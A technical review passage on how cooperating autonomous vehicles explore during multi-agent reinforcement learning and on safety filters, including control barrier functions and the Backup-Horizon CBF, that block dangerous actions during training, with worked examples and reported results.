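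A curriculum chooses which scenes the vehicles practise on and when. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a curriculum to self-play in GPUDrive, which starts vehicles from recorded positions. Wang and colleagues mention a more adversarial approach, in which a second policy learns to create scenes that are difficult for the driving policy but still solvable. Solvability matters because if every possible action ends in a crash, the vehicle cannot learn which action was better, and the penalties may teach it to avoid any useful manoeuvre it made before the crash.

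TerraZero, by Wu and colleagues, generates hazards by rule. It can close a lane with traffic cones, place workers beside them, leave a group of crashed cars in one of four arrangements, or send pedestrians across the road away from any crossing. The hazards change from episode to episode, so vehicles cannot memorise them. The resulting policy scored 70.9 out of 100 on InterPlan, a benchmark of rare situations such as roadworks, accident sites and jaywalkers. The best earlier system, a rule-based planner, scored 63.7.

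Wu and colleagues point out that InterPlan tests many of the same hazards that TerraZero generates. The score is therefore good evidence that vehicles benefit from practising a hazard, but weaker evidence that they can handle one left out of training. On a larger version of the test, the policy scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for progress along the route. A team that adds hazards should check that its vehicles still learn to pass them, since a vehicle that stops in front of traffic cones also avoids a crash.

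### Signs of a poor choice

Some problems with the practice setting show up before any formal test. For example, if vehicles do much better with copies of themselves than with replayed or rule-based drivers, they have probably learned a convention that only the copies share. More self-play is unlikely to correct this, because the copies already follow the convention. The team should vary the partners or add human data, and later test the vehicles with partners they have never encountered.

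Small changes to the simulator can reveal what a policy relies on. If hiding the give-way lines makes no difference, as in Tartu, the vehicles have not learned what the lines mean. If a 10% change in steering response sends them off the road, the policy has overfitted to one simulated car and is likely to fail in a real one. A sharp drop in performance on an unfamiliar map suggests that the training roads were too few or too similar.

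A high reward can also hide a fault in the simulator or the reward function. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that many of their remaining off-road incidents came from gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide. They found such errors by repeatedly training policies and watching videos of the failures. Those videos would not show a vehicle evading a red light, because the vehicle loses no reward and the episode looks like a success. To find these evasions, someone has to watch successful drives too, or count violations with a rule separate from the reward.

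The team can use the training records to check whether the vehicles had a chance to learn. For each hazard that matters on the road, the team can count how often it occurred, at what speeds, and how often a vehicle got through it without stopping permanently. If lane closures appeared 100,000 times and almost every vehicle waited in front of them until the episode ended, most vehicles did not find a way through, and the team needs to change how they explore.

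## Choosing how the vehicles explore together

Exploration methods differ in which actions the vehicles try and whether they try them together. In the simplest method, each vehicle acts at random independently. The most coordinated method uses a shared random number to commit every vehicle to the same plan for a whole episode. Coordination makes it easier to discover manoeuvres that need several vehicles, but it requires extra neural networks during training and sometimes communication on the road.

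### Random actions and entropy bonuses

Epsilon-greedy can be enough when the reward guides the vehicles at every step, and it needs no extra network and leaves the reward unchanged. In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2021) combined epsilon-greedy with QMIX in three battles from the video game StarCraft II. With frequent, hand-designed rewards, the agents won 75–98% of the time, and adding a bonus for novelty changed these rates by at most about three percentage points.

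Separate random actions waste many trials on repeats. Liu and colleagues calculate how long two agents need to try every joint action at least once. If they agree at each step on the joint action they have tried least, $m$ joint actions take $m$ steps. If they choose at random, the average is

$$m\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1m\right)$$

Two vehicles with nine actions each have 81 joint actions. They can try all of them in 81 steps if they agree on an order, compared with about 403 steps on average if each picks its actions uniformly at random. Even with agreement, eight vehicles would still have about 43 million joint actions to try.

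With QMIX, more random exploration can make the best joint action harder to learn. Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *MAVEN*, give an example with three actions. Two agents earn 10.4 if both choose A, nothing if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 in every other case. After trying all nine joint actions equally often, QMIX valued "both A" at 6.1 and "both C" at 11.9, so the agents chose C and lost 0.4 points. The error came from QMIX's restricted way of combining values, not from a lack of data. Mahajan and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of failure in games of this form and conclude from it that, within a fixed training budget, a higher exploration rate lowers QMIX's chance of learning the best joint action.

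An entropy bonus for each vehicle takes almost no computation, but it doesn't measure what the vehicles have already tried or whether their choices fit together. Suppose two merging vehicles each follow plan A ("ramp first") half the time and plan B ("mainline first") the other half. Each vehicle's entropy is 0.69 nats whether the two always choose the same plan or choose different plans in half of all merges.

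Measuring the entropy of the joint action doesn't solve this, because the vehicles that clash get the larger bonus. The entropy is 1.39 for the pair that chooses independently and 0.69 for the pair that always matches. *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration* (2025) combines a joint-entropy bonus with a bonus for reaching new joint states, to make mobile robots less overcautious.

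### Rewards for rare joint situations

A count bonus directs vehicles towards situations that they have seldom been in. A common version is

$$r_{\text{visit}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of times the fleet has been in joint situation $s$, including the present visit. The bonus fades quickly at first and then slowly:

| Visit number | Bonus | Bonus with a weight of 0.1 | Total bonus so far, unweighted |
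|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 2.8 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 18.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 198.5 |

The bonus for a situation shrinks as the vehicles become familiar with it, so engineers don't need a separate exploration timetable for each situation. A fleet that returns to one situation 10,000 times collects about 199 points, while a fleet that visits 10,000 different situations once each collects 10,000. On a road, the bonus can draw vehicles towards combinations that random actions rarely produce, such as a gap opening on the mainline just as another vehicle reaches the end of the ramp.

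It is hard to decide when two situations should count as the same. If the program records positions to the millimetre, no situation recurs, so every visit earns the full bonus and the bonus gives the vehicles no reason to prefer one situation to another. If the program divides the road too coarsely, it counts a safe gap and a dangerous one as the same situation, and the vehicles may stop exploring both after practising only the safe one.

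Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by counting only a few features at a time. In one of their tasks, two agents push a heavy box across a 15-by-15 grid. The agents and the box can occupy 11.4 million combinations of squares, but the reward depends only on which of the 225 squares the box is in. Their method finds features whose values the agents have covered unevenly, picks a rarely seen state as a shared goal, and trains separate exploration policies to reach it. For a merge, the useful features might be the order of the vehicles and the gap between them.

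In a StarCraft battle where agents received a reward only at the end, plain QMIX never won, and QMIX with a count bonus won 12% of the time. The shared goals raised the win rate to 48%, although results varied widely across the five runs. When the agents explored all features at once instead of a few, the rate fell to 9%. Every method failed in the hardest battle.

A count bonus can also cause problems if each vehicle keeps its own counts. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) notes that individual bonuses often lead to redundant exploration and delay the discovery of coordinated behaviour. It proposes rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the group's exploration. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) warns that independent novelty-seeking can disrupt established coordination. In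 the merging game, two vehicles that reliably follow plan A could each earn a bonus for trying plan B, and they would clash whenever only one of them tried it.

### Shared curiosity

Curiosity methods replace the count with a prediction error, so nobody has to define which situations are the same. Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a whole group. A first network $\phi$ has random weights that never change. A second network $\phi'$ learns to reproduce its output. Novelty is the remaining error on the joint observation $\mathbf{o}$, which contains what every agent observes:

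$$n(\mathbf{o}) = \lVert \phi(\mathbf{o}) - \phi'(\mathbf{o}) \rVert$$

The error is large for unfamiliar joint observations and shrinks as the second network trains on them. The group's bonus is

$$r_{\text{joint}} = \max\big[n(\mathbf{o}_{t+1}) - \alpha\, n(\mathbf{o}_t),\, 0\big]\times\sqrt{2\,b(\mathbf{o}_{t+1})}$$

The first factor rewards a move from a familiar situation to a less familiar one, with $\alpha$ setting how much the familiarity of the previous situation counts. The second depends on $b$, which is high when the new situation differs from earlier ones in the same episode. Agents therefore get little reward for going back and forth between two unusual situations.

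In one experiment, two agents earned 10 points per step if both stood on red landmarks, but landmarks worth 1 or 2 points were easier to find. With the joint bonus, more than half of 11 runs found the best solution. With individual bonuses, only two did, and many runs ended worse than those with no bonus. In a four-agent task, eight of 11 runs found the best solution with the joint bonus, two with no bonus and none with individual bonuses.

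In a third task, where one agent could push a box to its target alone, joint curiosity did no better than individual curiosity. Joint curiosity should therefore help most when a manoeuvre needs at least two vehicles, such as when one makes room for another to merge.

One curiosity module serves the whole group, and Toquebiau and colleagues found that training with separate modules took about 24% longer. However, the joint observation grows with each added vehicle, and their experiments used a fixed number of agents, whereas vehicles constantly enter and leave a road. The module also rewards novelty even when it isn't useful. For example, a five-car pile-up is an unfamiliar joint observation, so vehicles would be rewarded overall for reaching it unless the crash penalty outweighed the novelty bonus.

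### One plan for the whole episode

In MAVEN, the method of Mahajan and colleagues, a small network draws a random variable $z$ at the start of each episode. Every agent receives the same $z$ and keeps it until the episode ends. Each agent then picks the action that its value function rates best under that plan:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a Q_i(\tau_i, a;\, z)$$

where $\tau_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. In the merging game, one value of $z$ could stand for "ramp first" and another for "mainline first". Two vehicles that follow the same draw can try both plans without ever clashing. Committing to a plan also makes sustained manoeuvres possible, such as a full second of steady braking.

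Training could produce the same behaviour for every value of $z$, which would make the variable useless. To prevent this, MAVEN adds a reward for the mutual information between the plan and the resulting trajectory $\tau$:

$$I(z;\tau) = H(z) - H(z\mid\tau)$$

Here the entropy $H$ measures uncertainty about $z$ before and after seeing the trajectory. For two equally likely plans, the mutual information is zero if they produce identical driving and 0.69 if an observer can always identify the plan from the driving. The program estimates the mutual information by training another network to guess $z$ from the trajectory.

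Mahajan and colleagues tested MAVEN in a ten-step game where the agents had to commit to a path from the beginning. QMIX got stuck at a score of 10, while MAVEN reached the best possible score of 13. On a road, there is no natural starting point when every vehicle can receive a plan, and human drivers never receive one. A roadside unit could draw a plan for each group of vehicles approaching a merge, but the vehicles would need a fallback for lost messages. Engineers could also use multiple plans only to explore during training, then keep the best one.

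The information reward measures how different the plans are, not how good they are, so it can favor hard braking and sharp swerving because they are easy to tell apart. Similarly, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Topology Enhanced MARL for Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making of CAVs* that agents pushed to behave differently from one another will brake suddenly or cut in aggressively in dense traffic.

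### TPE-MARL: counting patterns of traffic

That paper is a revised version of the study in which Han and colleagues warn of too little exploration. Their method, topology-enhanced MARL (TPE-MARL), adds a count bonus and an information bonus to QMIX. "Topology" here means the pattern of relations between vehicles, such as which one is ahead, how fast each is moving and which lane each is heading for.

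In the original study, the simulated road is 250 metres long with four lanes in one direction. At its end, a quarter of vehicles turn left, a quarter turn right and half go straight on, so each has to reach a suitable lane in time. New vehicles keep arriving as others leave. Han and colleagues tested flows of 150, 250 and 350 vehicles per hour in each lane, with CAVs making up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of traffic. Traffic is fairly light even at the highest flow, with only six or seven vehicles on the road at once if they travel at 15 m/s. The study switched off automatic collision avoidance for both CAVs and simulated human drivers.

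Each CAV describes its situation with 38 numbers, including its own position, speed and target lane and the relative positions and speeds of up to six neighbours. For each relevant pair of CAVs, the program subtracts one description from the other. It keeps the length of the difference, which measures how unlike the two situations are, and turns its direction into a short code:

$$D_{ij} = \big(\lVert o_i - o_j\rVert,\ \text{code}(o_i - o_j)\big)$$

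Working with differences removes much irrelevant detail. For example, two CAVs side by side 100 metres along the road can form the same pattern as two side by side 150 metres along it.

The code comes from SimHash, a method that usually gives similar directions the same number. The program draws several random vectors in advance, takes the dot product of the difference with each, and writes 1 if the result is zero or positive and 0 if it is negative. Suppose the difference has only two numbers, (3, −1), and the random vectors are (1, 1), (1, −2) and (−1, 0). The dot products are 2, 5 and −3, which give the binary number 110, or 6. A pair of situations with a similar difference, (3.2, −0.8), also gets code 6. The opposite difference, (−3, 1), gets code 1.

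The program builds the traffic pattern $T$ from each CAV's relations with two others, the one in the most similar situation and the one in the most different situation. The whole fleet then receives the count bonus $1/\sqrt{N(T)}$, which is larger for rarer patterns.

The information bonus rewards interactions in which one vehicle's behaviour helps to predict what happens around another. A neural network compresses each vehicle's recent history into a few numbers and uses them to predict every vehicle's next pattern. To measure what vehicle $j$ contributes, the program replaces its numbers with random noise and compares the two predictions:

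$$\hat I_{ij} = \log p(T_i' \mid \text{all histories}) - \log p(T_i' \mid \text{vehicle } j \text{ replaced by noise})$$

Here $T_i'$ is the pattern that vehicle $i$ encounters next. If the network gives it a probability of 0.6 with the real history and 0.3 with noise, the bonus is 0.69. If vehicle $j$ makes no difference to the probability, the bonus is zero. Han and colleagues intend the bonus to compensate for what each vehicle cannot observe alone. But a neighbour can be informative without being cooperative. For example, a vehicle that forces everyone behind it to brake also reveals a lot about what they will do next.

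The total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{driving}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{visit}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{information}}$$

These weights are hard to interpret. As published, the driving reward gives 10 points per decision when every CAV is accelerating or keeping a high speed, and deducts 50 for a collision. A first visit to a new pattern would add only 0.1. But scores for whole episodes reach only about 60, which suggests the program rescales some of the rewards. A team that copies the method should measure how much of the total reward comes from each bonus instead of relying on the published weights.

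### Congestion and oversized patterns

Early in training, random actions caused so many lane changes and so much abnormal braking that traffic jammed. Han and colleagues therefore removed any vehicle that fell below a set speed. This kept traffic moving, but it also kept vehicles from learning how to clear a jam or resolve a standoff, because a vehicle that blocked another and was then removed never experienced the consequences. Engineers who use this shortcut should later turn off the removals, or start some episodes in congestion.

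Han and colleagues also compared patterns based on two other CAVs, four others, or every CAV on the road. Larger sets did worse, especially in heavier traffic, and Han and colleagues attribute this partly to excessive exploration. The number of possible patterns grows very quickly with the number of relations. If each relation has eight possible codes, four CAVs can form 8⁸ (about 17 million) combinations with two relations each, and 8¹² (about 69 billion) with three. Most patterns would then be new, so the fleet would earn nearly the same bonus whatever it did.

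### How much the bonuses contributed

Han and colleagues compared TPE-MARL with plain QMIX, multi-agent PPO, MADDPG and a deep Q-learning method that uses a graph attention network to weigh the influence of nearby vehicles. In their tests on five hours of simulated traffic, TPE-MARL had the highest success rate at every traffic flow and CAV share. Its vehicles also generally drove faster and changed lanes less often. Plain QMIX usually came second. In training, TPE-MARL's lead over QMIX grew with heavier traffic and a larger share of CAVs, as one would expect if it helps vehicles coordinate.

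In one recorded case, a CAV needed to move into the right-hand lane, but a slow human driver was in the way. Another CAV changed lane, and the first accelerated past the slow vehicle before moving over, although it could have dropped back and followed. Han and colleagues also claim better safety, but their test charts show minimum headway rather than collision rate.

The comparison with QMIX comes closest to testing exploration, but TPE-MARL adds the count bonus, the information bonus, the prediction network and the traffic pattern all at once. According to a note on the training curves, both QMIX and TPE-MARL originally received auxiliary rewards, but the note doesn't describe QMIX's. TPE-MARL's vehicles may therefore have done better because they explored more widely, had better information, or both.

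The revised study's design is better suited to this question. It adds a version of QMIX that keeps a network for representing interactions between vehicles but has no exploration bonuses, so comparing it with the full method can show what the bonuses add. The study also uses three lanes, flows of 400 to 700 vehicles per hour per lane, five random seeds and four rival methods that each explore differently.

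The revision also checks whether the same action is best in situations with the same code. Han and colleagues took 28,743 interactions between pairs of vehicles and used a search program with full knowledge of the traffic to calculate the best action probabilities in each. They then compared these probabilities between situations with the same code using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Over 92% of the divergences were below 0.3, which they interpret as near-identical. That threshold is loose, because the divergence is still below 0.3 when the best probability of braking is 80% in one situation and 20% in the other, with a single alternative action in both. Some situations that share a count may therefore need opposite responses.

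Han and colleagues argue that neither bonus affects what the vehicles finally learn, because the count bonus fades to zero and the information bonus levels off. This is true of the count bonus if training is long enough. But an information bonus that levels off at a higher value in some situations than in others would still give vehicles a reason to seek those situations out. The simplest remedy is to set the weights of both bonuses to zero for the last part of training.

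### Bonuses only for trajectories already judged safe

A trajectory can be novel because it is dangerous. Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, therefore give a novelty bonus only to trajectories that already score well. Their system drives a single vehicle from camera images. For each candidate trajectory, it predicts what the camera would see next and measures how uncertain those predictions are. High uncertainty suggests that the trajectory leads to situations that were rare in the training data. The reward is

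$$R = \begin{cases} S + \lambda b & \text{if } S > \delta\\ S & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $S$ is a driving score from 0 to 1 for collision avoidance, comfort and progress, $b$ is novelty on the same scale, $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, and $\delta$ is the threshold. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.9. A familiar trajectory with a score of 0.92 and a novelty of 0.1 earns 0.93. An unusual one with a score of 0.91 and a novelty of 0.5 earns 0.96, so the system learns to prefer it. A trajectory with a score of 0.85 earns 0.85, however novel it is.

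The bonus made little difference. On a benchmark scored out of 100, training on the driving score alone raised the result from 88.50 to 90.19. Adding the bonus with a threshold of 0.9 raised it to 90.36, while thresholds of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 gave between 90.21 and 90.25. About 99% of the sampled trajectories scored above 0.6, so the lower thresholds excluded almost none of them. A team that uses such a gate should first check how many trajectories it rejects.

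The way a system measures novelty also determines which manoeuvres it encourages. Sheng and colleagues altered human trajectories in 1,000 scenes of straight driving. Changes of direction received an average novelty score of 0.29, and changes of speed only 0.04. The researchers consider this correct, because a car that drives the same path faster or slower isn't doing anything very new. For cooperating vehicles, scoring speed changes so low would be a drawback, since one vehicle often makes room for another by slowing down.

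A fleet would also need a different safety score. Sheng and colleagues trained on recorded scenes, in which other drivers don't react. A lane change that is safe beside recorded traffic may be unsafe if the neighbouring vehicle is also trying something new, so the gate would have to be based on the vehicles' joint trajectories. It would also have to use the whole group's progress, or a vehicle that gave way could lose time and miss the bonus. Even then, the gate would only withhold a reward, so a vehicle could still try a dangerous trajectory.

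### When to reduce exploration

How long agents should explore optimistically depends on the task. In *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Oh et al., 2023), each agent estimated a range of possible outcomes for every action. Agents started out optimistic, judging actions by the best outcomes in that range, and gradually shifted to using the whole range. They all followed the same timetable, so they were willing to take the same risks at the same time. Longer timetables improved results in two very hard StarCraft battles but worsened them in an easy one.

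Engineers should therefore base the reduction in exploration on what the vehicles have practised. Before lowering the exploration rate, they can check that the vehicles have completed each important joint manoeuvre many times at every traffic density, and that the policy can still perform it with exploration switched off. They can then reduce exploration in stages, saving a copy of the policy before each one. Liu and colleagues use a simpler schedule, in which the share of actions chosen by the exploration policies falls linearly to zero.

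Random actions are usually the first thing to reduce, because they disturb every other vehicle's learning. The important rate is the one for the whole fleet. Even if each of eight vehicles acts at random only 1.3% of the time, there is a 10% chance that at least one does so at a given moment. The fleet can also explore together in some episodes and drive normally in the rest, which gives every vehicle some experience with predictable partners.

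The training records can show whether the rate is wrong:

| What the engineers see | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted joint manoeuvre earns more than the learned policy | Exploration stopped too early, or vehicles never explored together | Return to an earlier copy and use shared exploration |
| Vehicles almost always choose the same action, but final scores differ widely between runs | Exploration stopped too early | Reduce it more slowly |
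| The policy does well with exploration off but crashes often with it on | The exploration rate is now too high | Lower it |
| Income from bonuses rises while the driving reward falls | Vehicles are seeking novelty for its own sake | Lower the weight of the bonus |
| Nearly every traffic pattern has a count of one | Patterns are too detailed | Use fewer relations or shorter codes |
| A manoeuvre that worked with exploration off stops working | Exploration is disrupting learned coordination | Return to the last good copy and explore less |

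The scripted manoeuvre is the most direct of these tests. In the merging game, forcing both vehicles to follow plan A would raise their payoff from 2 to 10, so vehicles that always slow down have either not found the better option or misjudged its value. On a real road layout, engineers can script one vehicle to open a gap and another to merge into it, then compare the fleet's driving reward with its reward under its own policy.

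A flat learning curve is weaker evidence that training can stop. Han and colleagues saw multi-agent PPO improve in several phases when CAVs made up 75% or 100% of traffic, so a run that looks finished may only be between phases. A small drop in reward isn't necessarily a reason to stop either. In Toquebiau and colleagues' four-agent task, runs with joint curiosity often got slightly worse just before a large improvement, as the agents left a mediocre solution to look for a better one.

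Average rewards can also hide rare failures. *CoopDistill* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, was designed partly to deal with infrequent chains of yielding that leave a whole group of vehicles waiting. A chain that occurs in one episode in 500 barely changes the learning curve. Engineers should list the episodes in which no vehicle moved for several seconds and replay them with more exploration, starting just before the vehicles stopped.

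## Blocking dangerous actions while the vehicles learn

However well a team coordinates exploration, some of the actions its vehicles try will be dangerous. A safety filter separately checks each proposed action and changes or replaces it if it would break a safety condition. Checking every action can prevent crashes altogether, whereas limiting average harm over a whole training run still permits individual crashes. The filter needs a way to determine in advance whether an action is safe, which on a road usually means calculating whether the vehicles could still stop.

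### Can the follower still stop?

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, define the safe distance as the smallest gap at which a follower can still avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can. Suppose the follower drives at 20 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s, both can brake at 6 m/s², and they must end up at least 2 metres apart. A vehicle's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration, so the gap must be at least

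$$\frac{20^2}{2\times 6}-\frac{10^2}{2\times 6}+2 = 33.3-8.3+2 = 27\ \text{metres}$$

When the gap is exactly 27 metres, the follower has to brake immediately. Before allowing any other action, the filter has to check that the gap will still be long enough afterwards. Suppose the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, and the leader brakes fully during that time. The follower's speed becomes 20.2 m/s and the leader's becomes 9.4 m/s.

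| | Starting gap of 30 m | Starting gap of 29 m |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after 0.1 seconds | 28.96 m | 27.96 m |
| Gap needed at the new speeds | 28.64 m | 28.64 m |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

With a gap of 29 metres, the follower may hold its speed but not accelerate.

The required gap depends on the assumed braking rates and delays. If a wet road limits the follower's braking to 5 m/s² while the leader can still brake at 6 m/s², the gap rises from 27 metres to about 34. Yan and colleagues also allow for reaction time. A one-second delay before the follower brakes would add another 20 metres.

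### Three ways to correct an action

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts filters into three types by how they change the learner's action. The follower with a 29-metre gap illustrates all three.

Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the follower can only hold its speed or brake. Chen and colleagues use masking in their merging simulator to rule out changes into lanes that don't exist. They replace the network's score for such an action with a large negative number, which brings the action's probability close to zero.

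Replacement lets the policy choose an action first, then swaps it for one the filter has verified if it is unsafe. The substitute can be a random safe action or a fail-safe one, such as braking at 6 m/s².

Projection picks the safe action closest to the one proposed:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \text{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{such that } \hat a \text{ is safe}$$

Here that means holding speed, which changes the proposed acceleration by 2 m/s² instead of 8. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is obvious for accelerations but not for actions like "move left" and "slow down".

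Krasowski and colleagues tested all three types on a balancing pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. All three kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms. Neither task involves other traffic, though, and on a road, a vehicle that suddenly brakes at full force is a hazard to the one behind it.

### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

A control barrier function (CBF) is a measure of safety margin, $h$, with a rule on how fast it may shrink. The margin is zero or positive when the situation $x$ is safe, and the rule is

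$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0<\lambda\le 1$$

where $k$ counts time steps. In words, the margin may lose at most a share $\lambda$ of its size in each step. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, a margin of 10 metres may fall to 8 metres, then to 6.4, and so on without ever becoming negative. A CBF filter usually works by projection and picks the control closest to the policy's proposal that obeys the rule.

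The rule protects a vehicle only if the vehicle can always obey it. Suppose the margin is the distance to a stopped vehicle, less the required clearance. A car approaching at 20 m/s covers 2 metres in each 0.1-second step. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the rule doesn't require braking until the margin is down to 10 metres, but the car needs 33 metres to stop. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.03 would prevent the crash, but the car would have to start braking at a margin of about 67 metres, twice its stopping distance.

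*Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020) used a one-step rule of this kind to check the lane changes of a single learning car. If no control could carry out the chosen manoeuvre safely, the filter tried the other manoeuvres in order of their learned value, and if none was safe, the car made an emergency stop. The safety proof assumes that at every step some control obeys the rule, which is false in the example of the stopped vehicle.

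### Planning every vehicle's stop

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, introduced the Backup-Horizon CBF, which removes this assumption. At every step, each vehicle broadcasts its state and route. Each then predicts what would happen if it and its neighbours braked as hard as possible to a standstill while steering along their routes. The smallest margin at any moment during these stops is the backup value, $B$, and the rule applies to $B$ instead of the present margin:

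$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

In the two-car example, $B$ is the gap minus the 27 metres needed, so it is 3 metres when the gap is 30. Accelerating for one step would reduce it to 0.32 metres, which is acceptable with $\lambda$ = 1 because $B$ only has to stay at or above zero. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the value that Xu and colleagues chose after tuning, $B$ has to stay above 1.5 metres, so the follower would have to brake gently at about 1.5 m/s². A lower $\lambda$ makes the filter act earlier.

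With this rule, the filter always has a safe action available. If every vehicle can stop safely from its present state, beginning that stop is a safe action, and after one step the vehicles can still complete the rest. The prediction must cover a full stop, which takes 26 steps at 50 km/h, with braking at 6 m/s² and steps of 0.1 seconds.

Many earlier filters treat vehicles as circles or ellipses, which wastes space in a narrow lane. Xu and colleagues model vehicles as rectangles and use the actual lane edges, so they can require as little as 10 centimetres of clearance between vehicles and 2 centimetres from the lane edge.

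### Splitting the duty between two vehicles

If each vehicle checks only its own action, two vehicles can both count on the same free space. Suppose two vehicles' planned stops would leave 3 metres to spare between them. If each assumes that the other will brake and allows itself 2 of those metres, together they need 4 metres, 1 more than is available.

Xu and colleagues therefore divide the permitted loss of margin. The share of vehicle $i$ when it meets vehicle $j$ is

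$$\rho^{ij}=\frac{f^{ij}+\ell}{f^{ij}+f^{ji}+2\ell}$$

where $f^{ij}$ is how far $j$ lies ahead of $i$ (zero if it lies behind) and $\ell$ is 4.6 metres, the length of a vehicle. The two shares always add up to one. A follower 30 metres behind its leader gets about 88% of the allowance, because it is the one closing the gap. Two vehicles side by side get half each.

Dividing the allowance is harder when vehicles turn, because two movements that are harmless separately can together reduce the distance between vehicles by more than the sum of their separate effects. Xu and colleagues solve this by having both vehicles measure their movements along the same line, which each can calculate from the broadcast positions. When they tried a simpler equal split without this line, no vehicles collided, but in four of 60 runs the vehicles reached states from which the planned stops would have brought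 them closer together than the required clearance.

Each vehicle solves its own small problem, so the calculation took about 13 milliseconds per step, compared with 81 for one central filter. With 20 or more vehicles, the central filter took longer than the 100 milliseconds available.

### Results on a roundabout and an intersection

Xu and colleagues simulated 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection without traffic lights, using maps of real sites in Aachen, Germany. They tested different filters on ten policies that drove fast and often crashed. Each policy ran on both maps, although it had trained on only one. The table combines 60 one-minute runs for each filter. A run loses its guarantee if, at any step, the planned stops would break a required clearance.

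| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to the planned stop per 1,000 decisions | Vehicles finishing per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step rule, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Planned stop with a fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
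| Backup-Horizon CBF | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision under a one-step filter followed a step at which the filter's optimisation problem had no solution. Model predictive shielding checks the same planned stop as the Backup-Horizon CBF, but it replaces an unsafe action with full braking instead of making the smallest correction. It used full braking about 20 times as often as the Backup-Horizon CBF, yet almost as many vehicles finished. In these tests, making the smallest correction mainly reduced hard braking and did little for traffic flow.

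The same CBF can help train the policy. In pre-training, Xu and colleagues used it only as a reward, which penalised each action according to how far it would break the rule. Without a filter, the resulting policies had 0.05 collisions per kilometre on their training map, compared with 0.86 for policies trained with a reward based on time to collision and 0.71 for those trained with a one-step CBF reward. But on the unfamiliar map even the best group had 0.59, so a safer policy still needed the run-time filter.

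The filter's third use is to block dangerous actions while a policy learns a new map. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the ten unsafe policies on both maps with the filter on, and none of the 20 runs had a collision. When the vehicles used the time-to-collision reward without the filter, they collided 2.29 times per kilometre during fine-tuning.

### The test against 1,264 human drivers

Xu and colleagues then compared their vehicles with human drivers recorded by drone at the same roundabout. The recordings cover 1,264 cars and vans and 115 kilometres of driving. The researchers replaced every recorded vehicle with a controlled one of the same size, which entered at the same time and speed and followed the same route, so the learned policies did not drive among human drivers.

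| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Stopped before entering the roundabout | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Median jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

No vehicle collided or touched the edge of its lane. About 90% of the time saved came before the merge point, because the policies entered much smaller gaps. A human driver had a 50% chance of going first when the circulating vehicle was 3.9 seconds away, and the policies had the same chance at 1.4 seconds. In one case the circulating vehicle had to brake from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s, which a human driver on the roundabout would not expect. The filter permits this because it checks whether an entry is safe but ignores right of way.

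A distance of 115 kilometres is far too short to show that crashes are rarer than with human drivers. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence, but it holds only if the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts, start in a state from which they can stop safely, and all cooperate and broadcast their states reliably and without delay. It also applies only at the moments when the filter runs, ten times a second. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, 14 times the required clearance between vehicles, so even a message that arrives that late could invalidate the check.

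Xu and colleagues leave human drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and tests on physical vehicles to future work. Krasowski and colleagues stress that any proof of safety needs a model that covers everything the real system might do. Where other road users make some collisions unavoidable, engineers often guarantee only that their own vehicle will not be at fault.

### Safe action mapping and merging supervisors

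Two simpler filters choose among a handful of manoeuvres, and both were tested in simulations that included human-driven vehicles. *Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes one called safe action mapping. A vehicle can keep its lane, move left or move right. If the proposed manoeuvre is unsafe, the filter checks the others, and if none is safe, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. Random exploratory actions go through the same mapping, so the vehicles explore only manoeuvres that the filter accepts.

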